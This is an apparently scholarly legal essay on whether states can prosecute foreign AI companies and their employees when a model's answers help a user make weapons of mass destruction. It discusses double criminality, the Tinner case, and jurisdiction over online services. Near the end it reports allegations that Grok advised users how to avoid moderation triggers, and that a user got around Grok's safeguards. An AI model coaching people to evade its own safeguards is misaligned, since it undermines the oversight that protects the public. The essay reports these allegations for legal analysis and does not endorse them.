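If a company is guilty only when it knows of a danger, a safety test can create evidence for convicting it. Suppose two companies in F release equally dangerous models. One tests its model, records an alarming result and adds imperfect safeguards, while the other runs no tests. Under a rule that treats the test result as knowledge, P could convict the more careful company and might have no case against the one that ran no tests. Company lawyers might therefore advise against some tests or tell researchers to put less in writing.

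Recklessness has much the same weakness, because a developer that never saw the risk is not reckless. Wilful blindness helps only a little, because it covers a company that strongly suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, but not one that never considered weapons risks. Negligence removes the advantage of ignorance, since failing to test can itself be careless. But people could then go to prison for a mistake they did not notice, which most countries accept for only some offences.

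The danger to testing is easy to overstate, though, because a company that wants to show it took care will need records of what it tested and how it responded, and investors, insurers and regulators may demand them anyway. *Artificial Guilt* advises developers that risk assessment and transparency are their best protection from prosecution. That advice is sound only if courts distinguish a company that found a danger and acted on it from one that found it and did nothing. P's prosecutors could make that distinction by charging only companies that did nothing, but a developer in F would have to trust a foreign prosecutor's discretion, and its lawyers may prefer that it keep fewer records.

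## What changes when a state drops double criminality for weapons offences?

Suppose P can prove that the employee in Case C had the state of mind P's law requires. Under many countries' laws she would still have a good defence, because approving the release was lawful in F, where she did it, and courts can punish acts abroad only if they were also crimes there. Swiss, German and British law rule out that defence for certain weapons offences. Such a rule helps P a good deal against its own nationals who work abroad, but much less against a foreign company, because for acts abroad all three countries still require a personal tie between the accused and the prosecuting state.

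### Why courts look at foreign law

Double criminality protects people who obey the law of the country they are in. Petrig (2013) explains in *The Expansion of Swiss Criminal Jurisdiction in Light of International Law* that without it, someone whose work touches several countries may have to follow several criminal codes at once, and the codes may conflict. She may also not know that one of them applies to her, in which case it can hardly deter her.

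Countries differ in how often they require double criminality. *Comparative Study of National Legal Frameworks Governing Criminal Accountability for Offences* (Fournier, Curran and colleagues, 2017) compares twenty legal systems. China requires double criminality for every prosecution of an act committed abroad, while seven systems, including those of India, Russia and the United States, never require it. France requires it when a national commits a lesser offence abroad, but not for the most serious class of crime. The United Nations table of national rules lists it as a precondition in countries including Austria, Egypt and Finland.

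Fournier and colleagues note that no statute in Italy or Japan requires double criminality. Scholars there derive the requirement from the principle of legality, under which a state may punish people only under a law that applied to them when they acted. Currie (2024), in *When (and Where) is a Crime a Crime?*, discusses double criminality as a "principle of fundamental justice", the phrase in Canada's constitution for standards that the state must respect when it takes away someone's liberty. A parliament can drop double criminality whenever it likes if the rule is a courtesy to other governments, but it has to give people fair warning in some other way if the rule is part of legality.

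Unless an exception applies, Switzerland can try one of its nationals for an act abroad under Article 7 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* only if the act was also punishable there, or if no state had criminal jurisdiction over the place. The accused must be in Switzerland or arrive by extradition, and the offence must be extraditable. The sentence must not be harsher overall than the one the accused would have received abroad. Petrig adds that the judge must look into the foreign law unprompted, so the accused need not prove anything. The two countries' offences don't have to be identical, but the accused's conduct and state of mind must fit an offence under each country's law.

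Some offences unrelated to weapons are also exempt from double criminality. Switzerland can prosecute anyone it finds on its territory for female genital mutilation, or for certain sexual offences against children, whatever the law where the act took place. The drafters of the provision on genital mutilation argued in part that so many countries already punish it that double criminality would often make no difference. One could make the same argument about nerve gas, but it doesn't justify prosecuting someone for an act that was legal where it took place, which is when the exception matters.

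### The Swiss, German and British exceptions

Article 34(4) of the *Federal Act of 13 December 1996 on War Material* applies to acts abroad "irrespective of the law of the place of commission" if the act violates an international agreement that binds Switzerland and the offender is Swiss or domiciled in Switzerland. It therefore does not cover a foreign engineer who is domiciled abroad and only changes planes in Zurich, though the provision on genital mutilation would cover someone in transit who had committed that offence abroad.

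Article 6 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* normally requires double criminality, even for crimes that a treaty obliges Switzerland to prosecute. The War Material Act was a deliberate departure from this rule. It removes the double criminality requirement but adds a personal tie.

The treaty condition is hard to apply to individuals because the main weapons treaties bind states. It caused little trouble in the case of the Tinners, the Swiss engineers who helped Libya. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* that the three admitted to assisting Libya's production of nuclear weapons in violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Libya had joined. But if the user is a lone poisoner, no state has breached a treaty, and P's prosecutors would have to argue that private weapons work violates a treaty that requires states to forbid it. A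 court might well agree, since otherwise the paragraph would cover help for governments but not help for terrorists. The defence could still argue that a private person cannot violate a treaty that binds only states.

Article 34(5) preserves two of the Criminal Code's other protections. Switzerland normally cannot try someone who has been finally acquitted by a foreign court or has served her sentence abroad, and it must give credit for a sentence partly served. F could therefore protect the employee from a Swiss trial by trying and acquitting her. A decision by F's prosecutors not to charge her probably would not protect her.

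The Act does not adopt the Code's rule against punishing someone more harshly than the foreign law would, probably because that rule would in effect restore double criminality. If F did not punish the conduct at all, the court could not impose any sentence.

German law covers fewer people, and its reach depends on the weapon. Section 21 of the *Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz*, the German law on weapons of war, applies regardless of local law, but only if the offender is German; living in Germany is not enough. For biological and chemical weapons, it extends all of section 20 to acts abroad, including the rule on grossly careless promotion. For nuclear weapons, it extends only the parts of section 19 on conduct that endangers Germany's security, its foreign relations or peace between nations. A German engineer in F who helped someone towards a biological weapon through gross carelessness could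 therefore face trial in Germany, even if F punishes only deliberate help.

Germany also drops the nationality condition for some offences closer to an attack. Under the German Criminal Code's *Offences committed abroad against internationally protected legal interests*, German law applies to several nuclear and radiation offences, such as causing a nuclear explosion, wherever they happen and whoever commits them.

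The British provisions have much the same effect without mentioning foreign law. The biological and nuclear offences apply abroad to anyone the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* calls a "United Kingdom person". On their own, these rules would not cover a British citizen in F who helps a foreigner make a biological weapon there, because the foreigner commits no British offence to which the citizen could be an accomplice.

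Under section 50, the court asks whether the foreigner's act would have broken British law on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons if a UK person had done it. If so, the helper is guilty and can receive a life sentence. It makes no difference whether F punishes the weapon-maker, the helper or neither.

The section covers anyone who gives help inside the United Kingdom, including foreigners. For help given abroad, subsection (6) limits it to UK persons, meaning British citizens and several other kinds of British national, Scottish partnerships, and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. It does not cover a French engineer who lives in London but gives the help while working in F, though the Swiss Act would cover the same engineer if he were domiciled in Geneva. The *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* (2001) add that prosecutions in England, Wales and Northern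 Ireland need the Attorney General's consent, so a minister can stop a case if the diplomatic harm would outweigh the benefit of prosecuting.

### American law and its ties

The United States has no general double criminality requirement to drop. Congress usually extends an offence abroad by listing which connections to the United States are sufficient for jurisdiction. The biological weapons offence in section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, for example, applies outside the country when it is committed "by or against a national of the United States".

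| Provision | Acts abroad that it covers |
|---|---|
| Swiss War Material Act, Art. 34(4) | Acts by Swiss nationals and people domiciled in Switzerland that violate a treaty binding Switzerland |
| German law on weapons of war, § 21 | Acts by German nationals |
| UK 2001 Act, ss. 47 and 50 | Acts by UK nationals, Scottish partnerships and UK-incorporated companies |
| US § 175 (biological) | Offences by or against US nationals |
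| US § 229 (chemical) | Offences by or against US nationals, or against US government property |
| US § 2332a (using a weapon of mass destruction) | Use, attempts and threats by or against US nationals, or against US government property |
| US § 832 (weapons programmes) | Support for the programmes it covers, with no nationality listed |

The words "or against" give American prosecutors jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, which the European provisions lack. If U, the user, poisoned American tourists in F, section 175 would apply to him even though neither he nor the company is American. The company would still be hard to convict, because prosecutors would have to rely on the general accomplice rule, which requires proof of purpose.

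Prosecutors might also have to show that accomplice law extends as far abroad as the offence itself. In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), a federal appeals court considered a British executive accused of helping to bribe officials in Indonesia. The bribery statute listed the kinds of people it covered, and the court refused to let prosecutors use accomplice law to prosecute a foreigner who fit none of those categories. Section 175 differs because it also covers offences against Americans. A foreign helper could rely on *Hoskins* more effectively if the only link to the United States is that U is American.

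Some statutes contain no clause on acts abroad, such as section 842(p), which prohibits teaching or distributing weapons information. American courts presume that Congress meant these statutes to apply only within the United States. If nothing clearly rebuts that presumption, they ask whether the conduct on which the statute focuses took place in the United States. O'Sullivan (2018), in *The Extraterritorial Application of Federal Criminal Statutes*, argues for a strong presumption in criminal cases because courts should resolve doubt about a criminal law's reach in favour of the accused. In *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, she calls the legitimacy of this "focus" test questionable and urges Congress to act. The focus test gives no obvious result when an answer travels from a server in F to a reader in Ohio.

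Some federal appeals courts add a constitutional limit: due process requires enough of a link between a foreign defendant and the United States that the prosecution is not arbitrary or unfair. In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), an arms dealer living in Spain had agreed to sell weapons to men he believed were Colombian guerrillas planning to kill Americans. The men were working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The court found a sufficient link because he aimed to harm Americans, although no American was ever in danger. Other courts have required no such link for crimes that most countries condemn, such as drug trafficking at sea.

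The company in Case A had no such aim. If people died in the United States, a court would probably treat the deaths as the link. But if the police stopped U in time, the company could argue that it had neither harmed Americans nor meant to.

### What P still has to establish in Case C

Assume that P has copied the Swiss provision and that U carried out his attack in F, not in P. The location matters because courts usually treat a case as domestic, and do not ask about foreign law, when part of the crime happens on their own state's territory. According to Petrig, Switzerland extends this even to someone who helps from abroad with a crime that takes effect in Switzerland, by treating the helper as having committed the offence there. She doubts that courts should ignore foreign law when the place of the crime is a legal fiction of this sort. But as long as they do, waiving double criminality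 makes little difference to an attack inside P. The waiver matters when the weapon, the victims and the helper are all outside P.

If the attack happens in F, the waiver removes the employee's argument that F permitted the release. P must still show that she had the required tie to P. Nationality normally establishes that tie, but when she became a national can matter. Petrig reports that, under the ordinary Swiss rule, an accused who is Swiss at the time of judgment meets the nationality requirement. If the same were true of Article 34(4), an engineer could approve a lawful release in F, become Swiss three years later, and then face prosecution for it. Colangelo's rule against applying a law retroactively would bar that prosecution.

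The waiver does not alter the offence either. P must still prove that someone was working on a weapon, that the defendant promoted that work, and that she had the necessary state of mind. The case against the engineer who designed a control system for the Tinners failed because there was no main offence, and waiving double criminality would not have changed that. According to Swissinfo's *Tinner assistant acquitted in nuclear smuggling case*, prosecutors had imposed a fine and a suspended sentence of 120 days. He contested the penalty, the court acquitted him, and he received 35,000 francs in compensation.

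A state that drops double criminality still has to get custody of the suspect. Article 34(4) helped Switzerland to charge Urs Tinner for work abroad, but he was arrested in Germany. Germany extradited him in May 2005, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). If he had stayed in a country that refused to extradite him, the Swiss charge would still have been valid but of little use. Extradition can also have its own double criminality condition, which P's parliament cannot waive.

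Proving the case was even harder. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland asked 18 states for help, and charges came more than seven years after the investigation began. By then some of the other offences were too old to prosecute. The Swiss government had destroyed material that Albright and Rietz put at about 900,000 files, and prosecutors rebuilt the case partly from copies that had survived elsewhere. P might face a similar search for the employee's emails and test reports, most of which are on servers owned by her employer in F.

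### Can P charge the employee alone?

Urs Tinner's work in Malaysia is the closest real parallel to Case C. He had been a technical consultant to SCOPE, a Malaysian company, and Swissinfo reported that Swiss authorities were investigating whether he had knowingly contributed to nuclear weapons by making precision parts there for Libya. Switzerland convicted him. Albright and Rietz list SCOPE's directors and employees among many members and suppliers of the network who were never prosecuted. SCOPE said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

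P can therefore charge one employee without charging her company. It would have to prove her own contribution and state of mind, not just what the company did. That may be difficult if the dangerous test results went to a colleague. A provision of the British Act makes senior officers liable alongside their company, as the *Explanatory Notes* explain. It applies only if the company itself committed an offence, and a company incorporated in F is not a UK person. For acts outside the United Kingdom, prosecutors would probably have to charge the employee directly under section 47 or 50.

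P also does not need jurisdiction over U. The Tinners' conviction suggests this is true for Switzerland, since Khan and the Libyans were neither Swiss nor within reach of a Swiss court. In Britain, the hypothetical in section 50 is meant for cases where British courts have no jurisdiction over U.

P could charge the employee even if she had argued for stronger safeguards and lost. Prosecutors might decide that charging her would be unfair, or they might use the charge to pressure her to testify about her colleagues. Her testimony might be valuable, but P would still lack a waiver that covered those colleagues.

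### When does a company count as a national?

British law is the clearest on this question. A company is a UK person if it is incorporated in the United Kingdom, wherever its owners, customers and computers are. Google DeepMind's British company, for instance, is a UK person even though an American group owns it, but the American parent is not. An overseas branch has the same status as the British company because it is part of that company. A subsidiary incorporated abroad does not, so P would need evidence that the British parent itself gave the help, for example by approving the release.

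The other statutes fit companies less well. German courts cannot convict companies of crimes, though the authorities can fine them, and section 21 uses a word that means a German person. Swiss courts can convict a company, but mainly when its poor organisation makes it impossible to identify the individual responsible. Article 34(4) also does not define when a company is "Swiss" or "domiciled". The American biological weapons law takes its definition of a national from immigration law, where the term covers citizens and people who owe permanent allegiance to the United States.

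The company in Case A is foreign under any test P might adopt. The waiver does not help P, because it applies only to nationals and, in Switzerland, to residents. P has to base jurisdiction on the attack in its own territory, and it generally does not need the waiver for that.

Case B can turn out differently because more people take part. The original developer is foreign and outside the waiver. But if the person who stripped out the safeguards is a citizen of P living in F, P could charge him even if F's law allowed what he did. The same is true of a citizen of P who runs the hosting company or contributed to the altered model. Each would have the same defence on the facts as a foreign colleague who did the same work, but P would have jurisdiction over its own citizen.

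### A waiver for weapons offences does not cover AI safety rules

Suppose P makes it a crime to release a powerful model without testing it for weapons risks, and F has no such rule. The employee in Case C approves an untested model for release. P cannot use a provision like Article 34(4) to punish her for that, because the Swiss waiver applies only to the offences in the same Article. The German and British provisions also cover only named weapons offences. If P wanted its safety rules to apply to its citizens abroad, its parliament would have to enact and justify that extension separately.

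A prosecutor might try to enforce the safety rules through the weapons offence. If careless assistance is a crime, P's judges have to decide what a careful manager would have done. They may naturally look to P's testing rules, and might call the employee negligent for doing in F what P forbids at home. The dispute would then be about AI regulation, even though the charge was a weapons offence. Criddle's objection to laws that subject a people to norms they have not endorsed would reasonably apply to the people of F. A fairer court would judge her by what competent developers in F did at the time, and treat P's rules as evidence of good practice at most.

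This risk is much smaller when the charge requires knowledge. An employee who knows that U is making a poison and keeps U's account open has done wrong under any sensible testing regime, and the court need not consider P's release rules.

### Where two countries' laws are likely to differ

Most frontier AI companies are in countries that outlaw chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For them, waiving double criminality matters mainly because countries differ on what counts as assistance and how much the helper must have known or intended. Some countries may still lack a criminal ban on chemical weapons, given how many parties to the chemical weapons treaty had reported none by 2014.

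In one example, F is the United States and P is Switzerland. The employee is a Swiss citizen in California, and U is a lone user in Texas who makes a biological weapon. Both countries punish U's conduct severely, but they may disagree about the employee's, because American accomplice law usually requires purpose, while Swiss law accepts conditional intent.

| The employee's state of mind | American accomplice law | Swiss charge if double criminality applied | Swiss charge under Article 34(4) |
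|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted U to succeed | Guilty | Possible | Possible |
| She knew U's plan and kept serving him | Unsettled | Doubtful | Possible |
| She saw that someone might misuse the model and accepted it | Not guilty | Unlikely | Possible |
| She carelessly overlooked the danger | Not guilty | Unlikely | Only if Article 34(3) covers careless assistance |

The waiver makes no difference in the first row, might decide the case in the second, and matters most in the third, where no American statute discussed so far clearly makes her an accomplice. If people died, reckless homicide might be an American crime that matches the Swiss one. Double criminality would then depend on the outcome of U's attack, which is an odd basis for deciding whether her earlier approval was punishable.

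The two countries also differ over how much the help must have contributed, and Swiss law requires more. If U read the model's answer and then did what he had planned anyway, the employee might escape a Swiss conviction for promotion, whereas an American court could have convicted her if she had shared his purpose. Even when P waives double criminality, it must prove every element of its own offence and cannot combine the broader parts of the two countries' laws.

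In this example, the supposed haven punishes biological weapons work with up to life in prison, but it has made a different choice about when ordinary businesses become accomplices. P can decide that the wider Swiss-style standard is right, but it would be mistaken to describe the waiver as closing a gap left by a country that tolerates these weapons.

### Did the employee have fair warning?

The best reason to waive double criminality is that some people do move to escape the law. If P required double criminality, a citizen who wanted to help a poisoner could do it from the country with the narrowest law on assistance. Overlapping jurisdiction makes that harder, and Petrig, despite her doubts, accepts that a dense net of national laws can deny offenders a safe haven. But a waiver confined to nationals leaves a large gap, because it cannot stop a foreigner from using the same haven.

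Governments have made similar arguments about other offences. *Do Not Do Abroad What You Would Not Do at Home?* (2020) examines prosecutions of nationals for bribing foreign officials, abusing children abroad and travelling for medical treatment that is illegal at home. The last example shows that a state can punish its nationals for conduct that other countries deliberately allow. *Transnational Surrogacy, Active Nationality Principle, and the Legitimacy of (Transnational) Criminal Law* (di Martino, 2025) discusses an Italian bill, passed in 2024, to punish citizens for surrogacy abroad regardless of the conditions that normally apply. Prosecuting nationals for making weapons of mass destruction abroad is much easier to justify, because hardly anyone defends a right to make them. Releasing an AI model is closer to surrogacy in that some countries may permit a release that others would forbid.

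The employee's strongest objection is that she checked and obeyed the law of the country where she worked, but was tried elsewhere. In Europe, she could rely on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting someone for an act that was not an offence "under national or international law" when they committed it. The European Court of Human Rights also expects the law to be accessible, and expects people to be able to reasonably foresee how it applies, if necessary with a lawyer's advice.

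P has a strong answer in the text of Article 7, which does not require the act to have been a crime where it happened. If P's weapons offence already covered nationals abroad on the day of the release, her conduct was punishable under national law. Colangelo's principle does not help her either, because P had authority over its citizen throughout. He gives sex tourism as an example of conduct that a state may punish when its national commits it abroad.

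Her nationality also gives her a reason to check P's law. The American Society of International Law explains the traditional view that nationals must obey their state's laws even when abroad. An executive who approves powerful models can be expected to take advice, and the Court has held that people in professional roles must take special care over the risks of their work. Chehtman (2008) would object that the offender's nationality is not a sound ground for punishing acts abroad. Most states and international lawyers disagree with him, so his objection is more likely to persuade a legislature than to win her case in court.

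Existing judgments favour P where the accused knew what he was helping. Van Anraat complained that Dutch law had not made his liability clear enough. The European Court rejected the complaint because international law already prohibited the use of mustard gas when he was supplying its ingredients. In *Al Kassar*, the American court held that a defendant need not foresee prosecution in the United States, as long as he would reasonably understand that his conduct was criminal and could be prosecuted somewhere. A person almost anywhere who knowingly helps U make a poison would understand this.

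She replies that she did not make a poison and did not know U. She knew that biological weapons were illegal, but she may not have known that approving a general-purpose product could amount to promoting them. No court had yet treated a model release as promotion, and the Swiss verb *fördern* ("promote") is broad enough that even a careful lawyer might have been unsure. Van Anraat and Al Kassar each knew a good deal about what their customers intended, so their cases are a poor guide to the liability of someone who only recognised a risk.

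The newness of the technology does not excuse her by itself, because Article 7 allows courts to apply the existing wording of an offence to new facts, and someone must be the first person prosecuted for any offence. But the argument that everyone condemns the conduct gets weaker as the level of fault required for conviction falls. Nearly everyone agrees that knowingly helping a poisoner is criminal, but there is no such agreement about accepting a small risk of misuse or failing to run a test that F does not require.

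P could answer most of the complaint by waiving double criminality for intentional and knowing help but keeping it for careless help. Cases of careless help would include many of the disputes that are really about AI safety policy. P could also publish guidance on which releases its prosecutors regard as promotion, and limit the waiver to people who had the necessary tie when they acted. A manager who moved to F for its looser testing rules would escape punishment in P unless P could rely on another ground. This is a drawback, but it arises in the area where F has the best claim to set its own rules.

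## Where is the offence committed when the model is an online service?

Waiving double criminality does not help P against the foreign company in Case A, but P can treat the case as domestic if its courts can locate the company's offence in P. P then needs no clause extending its law abroad, and its judges need not ask whether F allows what the company did. Extradition law's separate double criminality requirement still applies.

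The location sometimes decides whether there is an offence. The British nuclear weapons offence covers acts outside the United Kingdom only if a UK person does them. A company incorporated in F that adds to someone's nuclear capability therefore commits the offence only if its act counts as done in the United Kingdom.

### One request, three countries

Suppose U, the user, types a question from a flat in P about a step that has gone wrong. The request goes to a data centre in a third state, where the company from F rents computers. The model generates an answer there, and the answer appears on U's screen. Three weeks later, U releases a poison at a railway station in P. The company's offence was arguably committed in any of the places where these events happened.

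| Step | Place | Theory that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model, sets its safeguards and runs the service | F | An offence happens where the accused acted |
| U types his question | P | An offence happens wherever any element of it took place, if the request is an element |
| The model generates the answer | Third state | An online offence happens where the server is |
| The answer appears on U's screen | P | Help is given where it arrives |
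| U attacks | P | A helper's offence happens where the main crime does, or where its effects do |

Three of the five steps are in P, but U took two of them himself. P's case is easiest if its law treats the people who helped U as having committed their offence where he committed his, and accomplice law often does. Section 9 of the German Criminal Code places a helper's offence both where the helper acted and where the main offender did. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *R v Robert Millar (Contractors) Ltd* (1970). A Scottish haulage company and its managing director sent a lorry to England knowing it had a dangerous tyre. The tyre burst there and people died. The court held that an English court could try the company and the director for their part in the driver's offence, although they had acted only in Scotland.

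On that approach, a company that helps U online is in the same position as if it had posted U a letter. *Millar* is only a partial guide, because the border in that case was within Britain and the director knew about the tyre.

Where the help was given matters when the statute makes helping a separate offence, as the Swiss and German bans on promoting weapons work do. Since 2016, French law has treated an offence carried out over an electronic network as committed in France if the victim lives there, but a French court would have to decide whether that rule covers a poisoning in which only the advice was online.

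The difference between the theories is clearer if U travels. Suppose he asks all his questions in Q, a neighbouring state, then returns to P to carry out the attack. P can still charge the company as an accomplice, because the main crime took place in P. But if P charges it with giving help, P would have to argue that the offence continued until U used the answers, because the help arrived in Q.

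### Töben's web pages

Most judgments on the location of online acts concern speech. Fredrick Töben, a German-born Australian, ran the Adelaide Institute, a Holocaust denial group. Between 1997 and 1999 he put articles on an Australian server. As far as the trial court in Mannheim could establish, only one person in Germany, a police investigator, had opened them. The court convicted Töben of insult over the web pages but not of incitement, because it thought any incitement had taken place only in Australia.

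The BGH (2000), as lawyers abbreviate the Bundesgerichtshof, disagreed. The incitement offence required statements capable of disturbing the public peace. The judges reasoned that the legislature had written a particular danger into the offence, and that the offence takes effect wherever that danger can unfold. They therefore located it in Germany. They also relied on Töben's aims, since he wanted Germans to read the articles and wrote almost entirely about Germany. (They sent the case back for retrial anyway, because the trial court had kept on a defence lawyer who was too afraid of prosecution himself to defend Töben properly.)

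An AI company has no such interest in P. The European Audiovisual Observatory also points out that the ruling covers only authors who publish their own views, whereas nobody at the company wrote the answer U received.

How this reasoning applies to weapons depends on how the statute describes the danger. The judges contrasted incitement with purely abstract offences such as drink-driving, which punish conduct because it is generally risky. They left open whether such an offence can count as committed in Germany once the risk has turned into harm there. Part of Germany's nuclear weapons offence names a danger, such as one to national security, but the offence on biological and chemical weapons names none. On this reasoning, a court could locate help with a nuclear weapon in Germany fairly easily, but for help with a biological or chemical weapon it would have to answer the question the judges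 left open in 2000. A prosecutor might instead argue that promotion has a result of its own, because it made U's work easier in the place where he was doing it.

The BGH's 2000 decision in Töben's case is no longer reliable authority on German law. In 2016, in a case about a speech given in Switzerland, another panel of the court held that a speech's capacity to disturb the peace is not a result that can place the offence in Germany. Parliament later extended the law to some publications from abroad, but it required a personal tie to Germany instead of adopting the broad territorial claim of 2000. The author must be German or have his livelihood in Germany, so the extension would not have covered Töben.

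In a passage of the judgment that is still relevant to chatbots, the judges doubted that Töben would have acted in Germany merely because a reader there downloaded his pages, and they were reluctant to compare a download with a letter sent across the border. A chatbot's answer is closer to a letter, because the company's system composes it for one person and sends it to him, whereas Töben's pages sat on a server in the same form for everyone. But U still had to ask for the answer, which a court might consider decisive.

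### The English "substantial measure" test

The defendants in *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010) wrote and edited racist material in England and uploaded it to a server in Torrance, California. They argued that they had published it only in California, where they said it was lawful. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. According to Inner Temple Library's summary, *R v Sheppard; R v Whittle* (2010), English courts had jurisdiction because "a substantial measure" of the alleged activities had taken place in England.

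The court gave little weight to the server's location. According to SCL's *The Internet and Criminal Jurisdiction* (2010), a commentary by the internet lawyer Julia Hörnle, the court called it "merely a stage in the transmission of the material". The court considered whom the men wanted to reach, and the site quoted postage for sending printed copies to English addresses. The court did not require evidence of how many people in England had visited the site.

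*Sheppard* was an easy case because the defendants did their work in England. Hörnle observes in her commentary for SCL that if they had written and edited the material abroad for English readers, a literal count would find two connections abroad and only one in England. She thinks it may be more relevant to ask whether the defendants targeted England.

For the company in Case A, how much of the offence took place in P depends on the charge. If P charges the company as an accomplice to U's murders, almost everything that makes up the crime happened in P. If P charges the company with an offence of its own for providing help, the training, the safeguards and the running of the service were all abroad, and the answer was only received in P. A court that required a substantial measure of the company's own activities to take place in P might find that too little did.

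The description of the server as a stage in transmission fits an AI service less well than a website, because U's answer does not exist until a computer in the third state generates it. One could argue that the company produces its help there. That rule would work poorly in practice, because a provider may send requests to whichever machines are free. Two answers in one conversation could come from different countries, and a company could choose which criminal law applies to it by renting computers in a lenient country.

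### The Yahoo litigation

In 2000, two French associations sued Yahoo because people in France could view auctions of Nazi objects on its American site. French law forbids displaying such objects in public. A Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, held that the harm occurred in France and noted that the site showed French visitors advertisements in French. He ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France, with a daily penalty if it failed. Yahoo asked the American courts to declare the order unenforceable. A federal appeals court dismissed that suit in 2006 without settling whether the order could be enforced.

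Those were civil proceedings, but a criminal case followed against Timothy Koogle, Yahoo's former chief executive. The Paris criminal court accepted in 2002 that it could try him, but acquitted him a year later because letting other people auction the objects did not amount to justifying Nazi crimes. An appeal court upheld the acquittal in 2005. In a case against an AI company, P's courts might likewise readily accept that the offence took place in P and then find that running a general service did not make the company a participant.

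### Telegram and Grok in the French courts

France is now pursuing the people behind two other foreign services. French police arrested Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport in August 2024. He was released on bail of five million euros and had to report to the police twice a week (Fortune, 2024). The charges include refusing to give information to authorised officials, laundering the proceeds of crime, and complicity in distributing hacking software and pornographic images of minors (UA.News, *Durov says Telegram is under investigation in Spain over GDPR*).

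Durov's lawyers have asked the Paris appeal court to dismiss the charges and have challenged the constitutionality of the case, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025). France has since lifted his travel ban. Internetua's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026), citing AFP, reports that investigators questioned him again for more than six hours in July 2026. His lawyers maintain that nobody has produced evidence for the accusations. No trial was publicly known by early December.

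Durov is an imperfect example of a foreign provider because he has both French and Emirati nationality, according to i24NEWS's *موسكو تصعّد ضد مؤسس تلغرام*. France could claim jurisdiction over him as its national even if he had done everything in Dubai. But for lesser offences committed abroad, France requires double criminality, meaning that the act must also be punishable where it was committed. Prosecutors avoid this requirement by locating the offences in France.

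The investigation of X and its chatbot Grok is closer to AI uplift because some of the suspected offences concern what a model produced. In May 2026 the Paris public prosecutor's office listed nine groups of suspected offences, including spreading algorithm-generated sexual images of people without their consent and denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok (Parquet de Paris, 2026). *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that prosecutors took up the denial matter in November 2025, after Grok wrote posts in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. It also quotes their short territorial argument that X must comply with French law because it operates in France.

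X denies any wrongdoing, and no court is publicly known to have ruled on whether the prosecutors' territorial argument covers Grok's output.

Even if it does, Case A is different, because Grok posted its replies on a public network with an office in Paris, while the company in Case A answered one man privately and may have no presence in P. The French list also includes running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, an offence aimed at providers themselves. None of the weapons statutes discussed so far has an equivalent for AI services, so P would have to rely on accomplice liability or a general ban on assistance.

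### Is an answer like a drum of chemicals?

A chemical dealer in F who ships a drum of chemicals to U in P is a familiar kind of case for P. Someone reads the order, packs the goods and writes an address in P on the label. The dealer may not know what U wants the chemicals for, but he knows to whom and to which country he is sending them.

An AI company may know much less. No employee reads U's question or decides to answer it, and nobody files a customs declaration for the answer. U may have registered under a false name, and his connection may appear to come from another country. These differences weaken any charge that requires knowledge and make it harder to argue that the company directed its help at P.

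Automating a service does not fully excuse the company that runs it. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council of Europe, compare the makers and operators of AI systems with a zoo manager who lets a tiger out and then pleads that tigers are uncontrollable. They argue that the system's unpredictability creates the duty of care. But they also think it disproportionate to punish everyone involved whenever something goes wrong, and suggest limiting liability to people who fell short of the state of the art or took no reasonable measures against the risk. Their argument supports a charge of negligence, but it does not establish that a company that never noticed U knew about him.

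Other differences help P. A dealer loses control of the drum when it leaves the warehouse, whereas an AI company provides help anew with each answer and can stop at any time. It usually holds the user's account details, payment method and conversation records, although P may struggle to get these from abroad. Providers sometimes use this information themselves. In July 2026, xAI sued a user, accusing them of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). A company that can identify and sue a user will struggle to persuade a court that it had no means of stopping that user.

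The case could change most if the company keeps serving U after a warning. Suppose the police in P write to the company on Monday, name U's account and explain what they think he is making. The company answers three more of his questions before closing the account on Friday. It knew from the letter what U was planning and where he was, and knowing his location ties those three answers to P. It could also still have refused to answer, unlike a chemical dealer who receives the same letter after delivery.

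P would still have to show that those three answers helped. If U had already solved his problem on Sunday and was now only asking about train times, the warning came too late to make the company an accomplice. The company might also ask why the police had waited. Durov initially blamed the French authorities for failing to alert Telegram to the alleged crimes, although they knew how to contact him, according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*. That is a fair answer to a charge based on knowledge, but a poor one if the company ignored its own alerts.

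A provider's response to general complaints can matter too. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok, in November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX, la société de Musk* reports Virginia's allegations that Grok advised users to avoid the words that triggered moderation, and that the sexual images continued after image generation became a feature for paying subscribers. X's safety team replied that it had blocked such requests and worked with the police against the people making them. If P could prove similar facts about weapons advice, it would have evidence that the company knew of the misuse and kept selling the service.

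### The reseller's position

Suppose U bought access from a reseller and never had an account with the company. The reseller holds an account in F, passes its customers' questions to the model and sends the answers back. It collects U's money, deals with him in P's language and can see everything he writes.

P has a much better case against the reseller. If the reseller is in P, the police can search its office and charge it under domestic law. If it is abroad, its prices, language and advertising will probably show that it wanted customers in P. The courts relied on this kind of evidence in *Sheppard* and in the Yahoo order. The reseller cannot defend itself by arguing that another company's model wrote the answer, because it chose to deliver that answer.

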